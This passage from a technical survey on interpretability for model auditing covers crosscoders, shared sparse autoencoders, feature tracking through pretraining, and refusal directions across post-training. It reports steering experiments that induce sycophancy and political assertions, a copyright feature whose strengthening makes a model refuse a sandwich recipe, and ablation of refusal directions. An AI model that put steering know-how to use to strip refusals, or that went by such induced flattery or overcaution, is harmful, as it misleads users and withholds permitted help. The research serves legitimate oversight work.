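A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer. Among features with a clear steering effect, the scores of those that the new crosscoder reserved clustered at 5. Many of the standard crosscoder's most one-sided features scored 1. Scores for shared features were almost the same in both dictionaries.

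A high score can also result from a bad map. One feature with a score of 5 made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The same direction, mapped into Qwen, made it repeat phrases about "the user" until its text broke down. Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so a failed translation seems at least as likely as a missing concept. Linear maps of this kind also transferred probes worse than a rotation did in Alpman and Altun's study. An auditor could repeat the scoring with a rotation and check that the same map transfers directions for concepts that both models certainly have.

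The shared part of the dictionary passed a check of this kind. Jiralerspong and Bricken took steering vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in Llama. For each vector, they averaged the Qwen directions of the ten closest shared features, weighted by closeness. The resulting sycophancy vector caused Qwen to flatter users much as the original did in Llama. None of the three vectors had a cosine above 0.38 with any single feature, so the transfer did not simply reuse a feature already in the dictionary.

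### Political and copyright features

Besides the "CCP alignment" feature, the Qwen part of the dictionary contained narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". The Llama part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering Llama with this feature made it assert American superiority. Steering Qwen with the version carried over to it did not change its answers. The standard crosscoder found only a broad, less exclusive version of the CCP feature.

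In the comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model, a feature reserved for GPT-OSS controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political differences from earlier research but did not know about this one, so it is their best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences. A CCP feature also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication.

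Most reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag potentially concerning feature descriptions, then tested the flagged features by steering. A single training run can miss a real difference. Across five runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the broad CCP feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the narrower Chinese features two or three times.

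### Why a reserved feature does not show that the other model lacks the concept

In an ordinary crosscoder, training at least produces a relative decoder norm near 1. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, every reserved feature has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 because the design removes its connection to the other model, so the norm would be 1 even for a concept that both models represent equally well.

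Shared concepts can easily end up in the reserved parts. If Qwen had only 1,000 concepts with no counterpart in Llama (an invented figure), it would still have 6,554 reserved features, and any concept that lowers Qwen's reconstruction error could occupy the rest. A shared concept missing from the shared features could appear once in each reserved part, which is the same error as Latent Decoupling. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) likewise notes that many features in these model-specific parts correspond to shared concepts.

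One countermeasure is to penalize the use of reserved features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 48 crosscoders and compared reserved features with and without an extra penalty. The penalty pushes a concept into the shared features unless it needs a reserved one. A feature that stays reserved under both settings is a better candidate for a model-specific concept, though this isn't proof.

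Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents CCP alignment along a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not claim that Llama lacks the concept, which it could represent along several directions or in another layer. Refitting a probe on Llama would test whether the concept is readable there. If it is, the accurate finding is that the models use the concept differently.

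### A comparison in which the three groups did not appear

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a small dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a small mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

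Chaudhari and colleagues did not find the three clusters that usually appear when a model is compared with its fine-tune, so they had to choose the boundaries between exclusive and shared features themselves. They counted 910 MoE-only features, 3,226 dense-only features and 18,940 shared features.

These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same 0-to-1 scale as Minder and colleagues, but called a feature dense-only from 0.7 instead of 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.7, a dense-only feature's direction in the MoE model can be up to 60% as long as in the dense model, compared with up to 20% for a cut-off of 0.9.

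Chaudhari and colleagues' evidence against the shared features is also hard to interpret. With a standard crosscoder, the cosine between a feature's directions in the two models was near zero for many supposedly shared features, which they took as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates sharing. But they had trained the models independently, so unrelated axes would produce cosines near zero even for a concept that both models share perfectly. A few features had almost exactly opposite directions, which unrelated axes don't explain.

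The same issue may have affected their remedy, which gave designated shared features one direction for both models. In fine-tune comparisons, such features work well with a sparsity penalty 0.1–0.2 times the usual one. Here that setting gave poor reconstructions, and the penalty had to rise to about 0.7 times the usual one. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the models' activations differ too much for the old settings. Giving each shared feature a separate direction in each model would show whether forcing them to share one caused the problem.

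### SharedSAE

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their dictionary to find differences between models, while Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to give several models the same features, so that researchers need to describe each feature only once. They trained SharedSAE on base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 fire on each token.

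Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but SharedSAE selects features jointly. For every token, each of the four encoders produces a list of feature strengths. SharedSAE divides each list by its Euclidean norm, adds the lists, and selects the 128 features with the highest totals. Each model then keeps its own strengths for those features.

The division prevents one model from dominating the sum. Suppose two features have strengths (0, 1) in one model and (4000, 3000) in another, and only one feature can fire. Adding the raw numbers gives (4000, 3001), so the first feature fires. After the division, the lists are (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), which add up to (0.8, 1.6), so the second feature fires. In a test, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total without the division, while each model accounted for 25% with it.

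Training also requires each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations, so that a feature's number refers to the same content in every model. For half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model determines which features are selected for all four. An auditor who later runs one model alone needs this because they won't have the other models' activations. Gemma's reconstruction score when used alone was 0.727 with those steps and 0.155 without them.

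The table compares SharedSAE with two earlier shared dictionaries. In each training step, USAE uses the features of one randomly chosen model to reconstruct the activations of all the models. SPARC selects features jointly, but it does not balance the models' contributions or train for use with one model. "Alone" means that each model's features are selected using only its own activations.

| Dictionary | Variance explained: joint / alone | Median firing correlation: joint / alone |
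|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | – / 0.831 | – / 0.43 (best matches) |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 / 0.803 | 0.901 / 0.785 |
| USAE | – / 0.760 | – / 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.732 / 0.613 | 0.937 / 0.000 |

SharedSAE explains almost as much variance as four separate SAEs. An ordinary crosscoder explained only 0.574 of the variance on average, mainly because it reconstructed Gemma badly. The correlations for USAE and SPARC come from shorter training runs than their reconstruction scores, which may disadvantage both methods somewhat.

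### Sharing that the selection creates

SPARC has the highest correlation in the table with joint selection and one of the lowest with separate selection for each model. Joint selection raises the correlation because it makes a feature fire on the same tokens in every model, even if its activation strengths are unrelated across models.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a joint selection switches a feature on at the same 1% of tokens in two models. When it is on, its strengths in the two models vary independently, both with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over all tokens, including those where the feature is off, the correlation is approximately

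μ² / (μ² + σ²)

If σ is half of μ, this gives 0.8, even though the strengths are unrelated. An auditor should therefore measure sharing with features selected separately for each model, which is also how a monitor would select them.

SPARC's overall median correlation of zero is also somewhat misleading. With Gemma alone, SPARC selected only about 7,700 of its features, compared with about 31,100 with OLMo alone. Among the features selected with Gemma, the median correlations between Gemma and the other models were 0.74 to 0.77. The overall median is zero because rare features outnumber these. SPARC therefore shares common features quite well but rare ones hardly at all, which matters to an auditor tracking a rare concept such as deception.

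SharedSAE's agreement of 0.785 is about as high as that of the best matches (0.77) between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds. Part of this agreement comes from the training objective, since an earlier version's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 without the requirement to reconstruct the other models.

The selection can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, because a feature that just misses the top 128 in the other can look absent there even though the encoder detects it. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 SharedSAE features seemed specific to one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of them still did, while 497 turned out to be shared and the rest fired too rarely to classify. Ognev and colleagues then checked the encoders' raw responses, without the selection, for the 66 most doubtful features from the larger sample. Of these, 41 were shared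 and 24 responded in a single model.

These 24 features do not show that the four models differ little, because the dictionary was built to favour shared features. It also leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, and that part could include concepts specific to one model.

### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

Ognev and colleagues can attach another model to a trained SharedSAE without changing its existing features or their descriptions. They run the original models and the new one on the same text and train only the new model's encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the original models determine which features fire, and in the other half the new model does. Attaching a fourth model to a dictionary trained on three took less than an hour on one GPU.

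The attached models explained about as much variance as they did with their own SAEs. When Ognev and colleagues held out each of the four original models in turn, the held-out model explained 98% as much on average. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in most layers, and 101% for both an instruction-tuned Llama and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B.

The descriptions transferred less completely. Only about 17% of the descriptions for 100 sampled features were clear enough in at least one model to pass the quality threshold. Those that passed had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. The dictionary can therefore save labelling work, but most features still lack a reliable label.

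Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead give each model a pair of adapters that map its activations into a common space and back, and train a single SAE in that space. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained for the four models in its training data, and 11% for OLMo, which they attached later without retraining the SAE. These figures look better than SharedSAE's, but they exclude what the adapters lose when mapping activations into the common space.

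In an audit, a deception feature that fires on the right texts in an attached model shows only that the concept is readable in that model, which a refit probe would also show. Like any frozen dictionary, this one lacks features for concepts that the original models did not have. The training text consisted of English educational web pages, so the good result for the instruction-tuned Llama is little evidence about features for refusals or conversations.

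### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The success of shared dictionaries may seem to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Their main evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours in vision and language models. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten closest images in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score was the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. More capable language models scored higher.

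Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 pairs are too few to detect more than coarse agreement. If the collection has only a few cars, a vision model and a language model will both pick those as a car's neighbours. With millions of pictures, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

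Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two other problems. Some similarity scores rise with a model's width even when the representations are unrelated, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers favours deeper models. To correct for both, they shuffle the pairs many times, recompute the final score each time, and find the threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. A score s with a maximum of 1 then becomes

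(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the link between language ability and similarity weakened sharply for measures of overall geometry, with the correlation for one common measure falling from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse measure, so the surviving agreement may be only about broad categories.

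Architecture can also produce similarity unrelated to learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found an average similarity of 0.86 between language models with random weights and 0.61 between trained ones. High similarity between two trained models is therefore not enough to show that they learned the same concepts.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify which transformations between two models still count as agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly attribute the conflicting results to some studies using stricter alignment criteria than others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar internal structure does not establish that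 two models represent the same thing.

These objections matter little for joint dictionaries. The strongest ones concern comparisons between images and text, whereas an auditor usually compares language models trained on similar text. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ranked the similarities between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A shared feature also requires only that both models have a direction that responds to the same inputs, not that they agree on all distances. Ognev and colleagues accordingly treat the hypothesis as background and claim only that a shared dictionary exists for the models they tested.

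The dispute matters more for rare concepts. Two models could get a good average score because they agree coarsely, yet still organise a narrow topic, such as kinds of deception, differently. An auditor therefore needs results for the particular feature, measured on texts that distinguish it from similar features, with features selected separately for each model.

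## Tracking concepts through pretraining checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run don't need the pairing steps that separately trained models require, but an early checkpoint may not represent the concept yet. An auditor can follow a concept backwards through the run to learn when it formed and whether a finding about an early checkpoint still holds for the finished model.

### Choosing the checkpoints

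Each model in the Pythia series has 154 public checkpoints, and a crosscoder needs more compute for each checkpoint it covers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) selects checkpoints using two measures tracked over training. The first is accuracy on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "have" to "has" after a plural subject. The second is the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of each pair of checkpoints, averaged over the test sentences. A jump in accuracy means that the model has learned something relevant to the task, but its activations can also change while accuracy stays flat, and a drop in similarity reveals those changes.

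Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B improved in stages, and their activations kept changing after accuracy levelled off.

| Model | Checkpoints chosen, by training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
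| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Evenly spaced checkpoints would miss most of the early changes. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000 of a 143,000-step run. Most features begin to form around step 1,000. If the checkpoints had been evenly spaced, they would have been about 4,600 steps apart, and only the untrained model would have come before step 1,000.

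An auditor has to adapt both measures. A model early in pretraining has no meaningful accuracy at refusing requests, so the AUC of a refit probe is a better guide to when a concept like refusal forms. The similarity measure also drops if the whole activation space rotates, even when nothing else changes. Repeating it after a Procrustes rotation would show how much of the drop rotation doesn't explain.

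### One crosscoder or one autoencoder per checkpoint

Bayazit et al. and Ge et al. each trained a single crosscoder on several checkpoints at once. The loss is the same as for a model and its fine-tune, with more terms for each extra checkpoint. The length of a feature's direction at a checkpoint again indicates how strongly the feature is present there. Ge et al. tested this reading by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature fires. The probes' error fell as the direction got longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoder also reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

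If a concept gradually comes to fire on different inputs, the crosscoder can split it into several features, each active at a different stage of training. Ge and colleagues found three such features that all fired on long repeated passages. An auditor who followed only one of them would see it appear abruptly and then vanish. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them active. Ge and colleagues found these features by searching all checkpoints for directions with a cosine above 0.7, and an auditor should run the same search before reporting that a feature has disappeared.

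The alternative is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, as *Features have life history. And we should care* does. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the features of neighbouring checkpoints one to one by the correlation between their firing patterns. A pair counts as a match only if its correlation is at least 0.5. This method can follow a feature as its firing pattern changes, and adding a checkpoint requires only one more set of per-layer SAEs instead of a new crosscoder.

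However, missed matches accumulate across checkpoints even if the model's concept never changes, because SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds differ. If each new SAE recovered a given feature 80% of the time (an invented figure), the chance of an unbroken chain over five transitions would be 0.8⁵, or 33%.

A chain can also stay unbroken while the feature comes to represent a different concept. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 20,000 tokens. Its match at the next checkpoint fires on 60 of those tokens and 40 new ones. The match after that also fires on 100 tokens, sharing 60 with the second feature but only 20 with the first. Both links pass with a correlation of about 0.6, but the first and last features correlate at only 0.2. An auditor should therefore also compare the first and last features directly.

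### The relative indirect effect

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without contributing to the task. To measure its contribution, Bayazit and colleagues calculate

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

and define the feature's indirect effect, IE, as m with the feature set to zero minus m with the feature left alone. Suppose that after "The drivers near the bus", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.1, so m = −1.79. With a plural-noun feature switched off, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.2, and m rises to −0.69. The feature's effect is 1.10. A positive effect means that the feature helps the model choose the correct word.

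The relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total over all the checkpoints compared:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ|IE|

The table applies it to four features with invented effects at three checkpoints.

| Effects | RelIE | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | The feature's role faded |
| 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | It began to matter and grew |
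| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | It persisted |
| 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | It came to favour the wrong word |

The last two rows have the same scores because the formula discards the effects' signs. It also discards their overall size, so effects of 4, 4 and 4 would give the same result as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. An auditor should report the effects next to their shares.

Bayazit and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effects of all features at once, which is much faster than switching off thousands of features one by one. They set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so two nearly equal effects, 0.09 and 0.11, would give shares of 0 and 1.

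To check the scores, they switched off the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, and measured the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage between the checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE in both Pythia and OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, which compares only the lengths of the directions, the averages were 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, and the lowest correlation was 0.71, on the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints. The test favours RelIE, since RelIE is itself an estimate of the damage from switching a feature off. Still, it shows that the gradient shortcut works, and that the length of a direction is a weaker guide to what the feature does.

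### Features that appear, persist and fade

Bayazit and colleagues described the most important features by reading the texts that activated them, without seeing the RelIE scores. The Pythia scores below are for the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, the OLMo scores for those at 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion, and the BLOOM scores for those at 6, 55 and 341 billion.

| Model | Feature fires on | RelIE | Role in agreement |
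|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The word ending "-ans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | Fades |
| Pythia | The singular noun "woman" | 0.55, 0.10, 0.34 | Weakens, then returns |
| Pythia | Plural nouns for people | 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | Appears, then weakens |
| Pythia | Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Appears late |
| OLMo | Plural nouns after words such as "most" | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | Persists |
| BLOOM | Main verbs, in English only | 0.78, 0.14, 0.07 | Fades |
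| BLOOM | Relative pronouns in several languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | Persists |

During pretraining, features generally shifted from representing particular words and endings to representing grammatical categories. In BLOOM, many early features covered a single language, and features shared between languages became more common by the end. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features than the European languages did, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation.

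These labels describe a feature's role in one task. The preposition feature hardly affected agreement at 1 billion tokens, but the model may already have recognised prepositions. A refit probe could test this.

Comparing too few checkpoints can mislead an auditor, who would have thought the "woman" feature was disappearing if they had stopped at 4 billion tokens. When Bayazit and colleagues compare two checkpoints, they assign a feature to the earlier one if the later one's share of the feature's combined effect is below 0.3, and to the later one if its share is above 0.7. At these cut-offs, the larger effect is only 2.3 times the smaller, so a feature classed as specific to one checkpoint can still have a substantial effect in the other.

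The crosscoder also captured later checkpoints less well. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. A concept that seems to fade late in training may therefore still be present but poorly captured by the crosscoder.

### The turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed before training. These mostly responded to individual tokens, which even random weights can tell apart, and gradually weakened over training. Most others began to form around step 1,000. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so this is roughly 2 billion tokens into training. Bayazit and colleagues saw the later part of the rise in agreement accuracy between two checkpoints on either side of that point.

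Before this point, the model mainly learns how often words occur and which words follow which. The features' directions then turn so sharply that those from before step 1,000 are almost perpendicular to those from after it. They turn more slowly later, and the final directions still resemble the ones from just after the sharp turn. A frozen probe trained on a checkpoint from before step 1,000 would therefore probably fail on the finished model, while one trained on a later checkpoint has a better chance of working.

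Most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is a high share, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 66%.

Complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features that Claude rated for complexity). In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

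The features behind a behaviour can also change while the behaviour remains. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features marking the end of phrases like "near the desk". The largest contributor to subject-verb agreement shifted among several of these features during training. Switching off a few dozen features was enough to disrupt agreement across checkpoints.

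The two-phase pattern appeared again in Pythia models with two other seeds and in a GPT-2 model, so it is not specific to one run. It also held when the crosscoder was trained on different text and when every second checkpoint was removed.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

*Features have life history. And we should care* followed Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, using SAEs on four layers of each model. It counts a feature as persistent if its chain of matches is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Only 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end of training qualified in the smaller model, and 49 of 4,114 in the larger one. Of these persistent features, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000.

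At step 1,000, the persistent features already fired on much the same tokens as in the finished model, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. To test whether this mattered, the study put the early directions into the final SAEs. This raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the features did. An auditor could therefore recognise such a feature early by the text it fires on, but could not use its early direction to steer the finished model.

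This contrast arises partly because the study selected features whose firing patterns correlated from one checkpoint to the next, without requiring the same of their directions. It also reports that 100% of the persistent features were present at step 1,000 under its strictest rule, but this is true by definition because that rule requires a feature to be stable at all six checkpoints.

The study used features' firing at step 1,000 to predict which would persist, with an AUC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Persistent features are so rare that these predictions are less useful than they sound. In the smaller model, only 4 of the 37 features rated most likely to persist did so. This is nine times better than picking at random, but an auditor using the list would still mostly track features that don't persist.

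### What happens when persistent features are removed

The study then removed all the persistent features at once, across the four layers, and measured the rise in prediction loss. It did the same with two control groups of similar size. The persistence control contained features that had not lasted but, like the persistent ones, fired broadly enough to cover the firing patterns of many narrower features. The other contained "leaf" features, which cover no narrower ones, matched for layer and firing rate. The brackets give 95% intervals.

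| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Persistence control | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 means the model's probability for the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average (geometric mean).

In the smaller model, the intervals for the persistent features and their control overlap between 0.51 and 0.90, so the evidence that persistence matters there is weak. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because the study removed each group on the same 32 texts. An interval computed from the per-text differences would be a better test.

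In the larger model, removing the persistent features clearly did more damage than removing the control, and this gap reappeared with other seeds. But removing the leaves also did more damage than removing the persistence control, whereas removing them from the smaller model did none. The results therefore support a link between persistence and importance more strongly than the idea that broad features matter more than narrow ones.

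The persistent features that most affected the loss were also hard to interpret. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 responded mainly to fragments of characters and other artifacts of text encoding. Removing these raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, raised it by only 0.001. A persistent, meaningful feature may contribute little to predicting ordinary text. It could still matter to an auditor, since a feature for deception could have little effect on ordinary text but a large effect on the few prompts where it activates.

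The study would probably have missed such a feature, because it treats any feature that fires on less than 0.5% of the sampled tokens as absent.

### A layer where tracking failed

None of the persistent features in Pythia-160M came from layer 11, the last layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features there fell from 612 to 39. The model's overall loss kept improving, so the lack of matches alone is weak evidence that the model had lost most of its concepts.

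The shape of the activations had changed. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread, fell from 84 at step 80,000 to 13 at the end of training. The SAE could no longer reconstruct them well, and replacing the layer's activations with its reconstructions harmed the model more than replacing them all with their average. With ten times as much training, the SAE had 38 active features instead of 37, and its reconstructions did only about as well as the average.

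Low rank alone doesn't explain the failure, since the SAE still worked on a layer of Pythia-410M with an effective rank of 6. In the layer where it failed, the abnormally large coordinates had also disappeared, and the remaining variation had moved into the directions that the model uses to choose its next token. An auditor should check how well the SAE reconstructs each checkpoint's activations before interpreting missing features, and use a refit probe or another layer where reconstruction fails.

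### Truth probes in OLMo-3

Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids having to match features between checkpoints. Wu and Wei did this at several OLMo-3 checkpoints, training probes to tell true statements from false ones with the paired statements described earlier and a million labels. The table gives the probe error (1 − AUC).

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
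| End of first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of second pretraining stage | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The early probe on the 7B model had an AUC of 0.71, so truth was already partly readable. It gradually became more readable until late in pretraining.

Some or all of the drop in error may come from the model learning more facts, rather than from a change in how it represents truth. A model can't recognise a false statement about where someone served in the army until it has learned something about that person. Testing each checkpoint only on facts it can already recall would help separate the two effects.

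### The earliest point at which a concept is recognisable

In Pythia, an auditor can recognise some common features by the inputs they fire on from about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The auditor can usefully compare these features' directions with those in the finished model only after the turn, and the features' role in a task can change much later. More complex features may not form until tens of thousands of steps into training.

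Any such date needs the untrained model as a control, because about a third of the persistent features in the two smaller Pythia models were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. An auditor should therefore date a concept from the first checkpoint at which a refit probe clearly beats both the same probe at step 0 and a text-only baseline. The true date lies between that checkpoint and the one before it.

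Little is known yet about when safety concepts emerge during pretraining. Most of the evidence concerns grammar in models with at most 1 billion parameters, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is small by current standards. *The Birth of Knowledge* studied semantic categories and found that their features emerge at clear thresholds of training time and model size. The OLMo-3 probes cover truth in larger models, but the first checkpoint tested is too late to show when truth became readable.

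## Tracking refusal, evaluation awareness and misalignment through post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. These stages shape refusal, evaluation awareness and many other concepts that auditors care about, so a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

### What each stage trains

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss for each answer token is −log p, as in pretraining, but the developer chooses the answers.

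Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the current model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave at the start of the stage, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls only if the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so doubling the probability of both leaves it unchanged.

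In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. One method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. If four attempts at a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the other two less likely. Developers call reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

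The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models from all these stages, so much of the public evidence comes from them.

### Refusal along one lineage

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B: the base model, the models after SFT and DPO, one from reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. At every layer, Labunets computed a direction as the difference between the average activations on harmful and benign prompts, at the position where the answer begins. Labunets then tested each direction by removing it and measuring how far the refusal rate fell on 60 harmful prompts.

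The base model rarely refused, and ablating its refusal direction made almost no difference. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all the prompts, and the direction controlled refusal in all four. From SFT onwards, the directions were closely aligned with the final model's at every layer.

The base model may still have a direction for refusal despite this result. It refused so rarely that ablation had few refusals to remove, whatever the direction represented. A fairer test would add the direction and check whether refusals increase. Galichin and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 2B also suggests that the base model already has relevant features, since features from its dictionary were enough to control the chat model's refusals. An auditor could safely report that refusal became active by the end of SFT, but not that SFT created it.

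The direction had a smaller effect after SFT than at the three later checkpoints, although its orientation and length changed little. An auditor who compared only directions would have missed this change. The comparison cannot show which later stage caused it, because the stages differ in data and optimization as well as objectives.

The wording of the training data also affects how the model represents refusal. Labunets fine-tuned the final model to refuse ordinary chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words across the refusals from 1 to 16. With more first words, the refusal representation spread over more dimensions, and a single direction accounted for less of the behaviour. If a developer rewrites its example refusals between two versions, the old direction may therefore seem to matter less even though the new model refuses just as often.

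### Refusal under different training methods

The OLMo-2 checkpoints that showed this stability descend from one another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead trained three separate models from each of three base models. They trained one with ordinary SFT, one with SFT on answers that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, and one with ORPO, which combines imitation with a term that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one.

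The table gives two percentages for each model. The first is how often the model complied with adversarial harmful requests, and the second is how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 / 60 | 45 / 43 | 22 / 34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44 / 36 | 39 / 1 | 3 / 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 / 62 | 37 / 24 | 19 / 32 |

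In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other two methods produced. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, the three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell from 0.80 to 0.72. In Qwen, the direction from SFT with reasoning remained distinct from the other two across the layers, even though this model complied with almost the same number of adversarial requests as the ordinary SFT model.

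The training methods also differed in which layers represented refusal most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of the refusal direction at each layer by the typical length of the activations there. After SFT and ORPO, this ratio peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama and 22 to 30 of Qwen. After SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. The best layer for a probe in one model could therefore be a poor choice in another fine-tune of the same base model.

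The components with the largest effects also differed. In Llama, the largest effect after ordinary SFT came from an attention head that suppressed refusal, while after SFT with reasoning it came from the MLP in layer 31.

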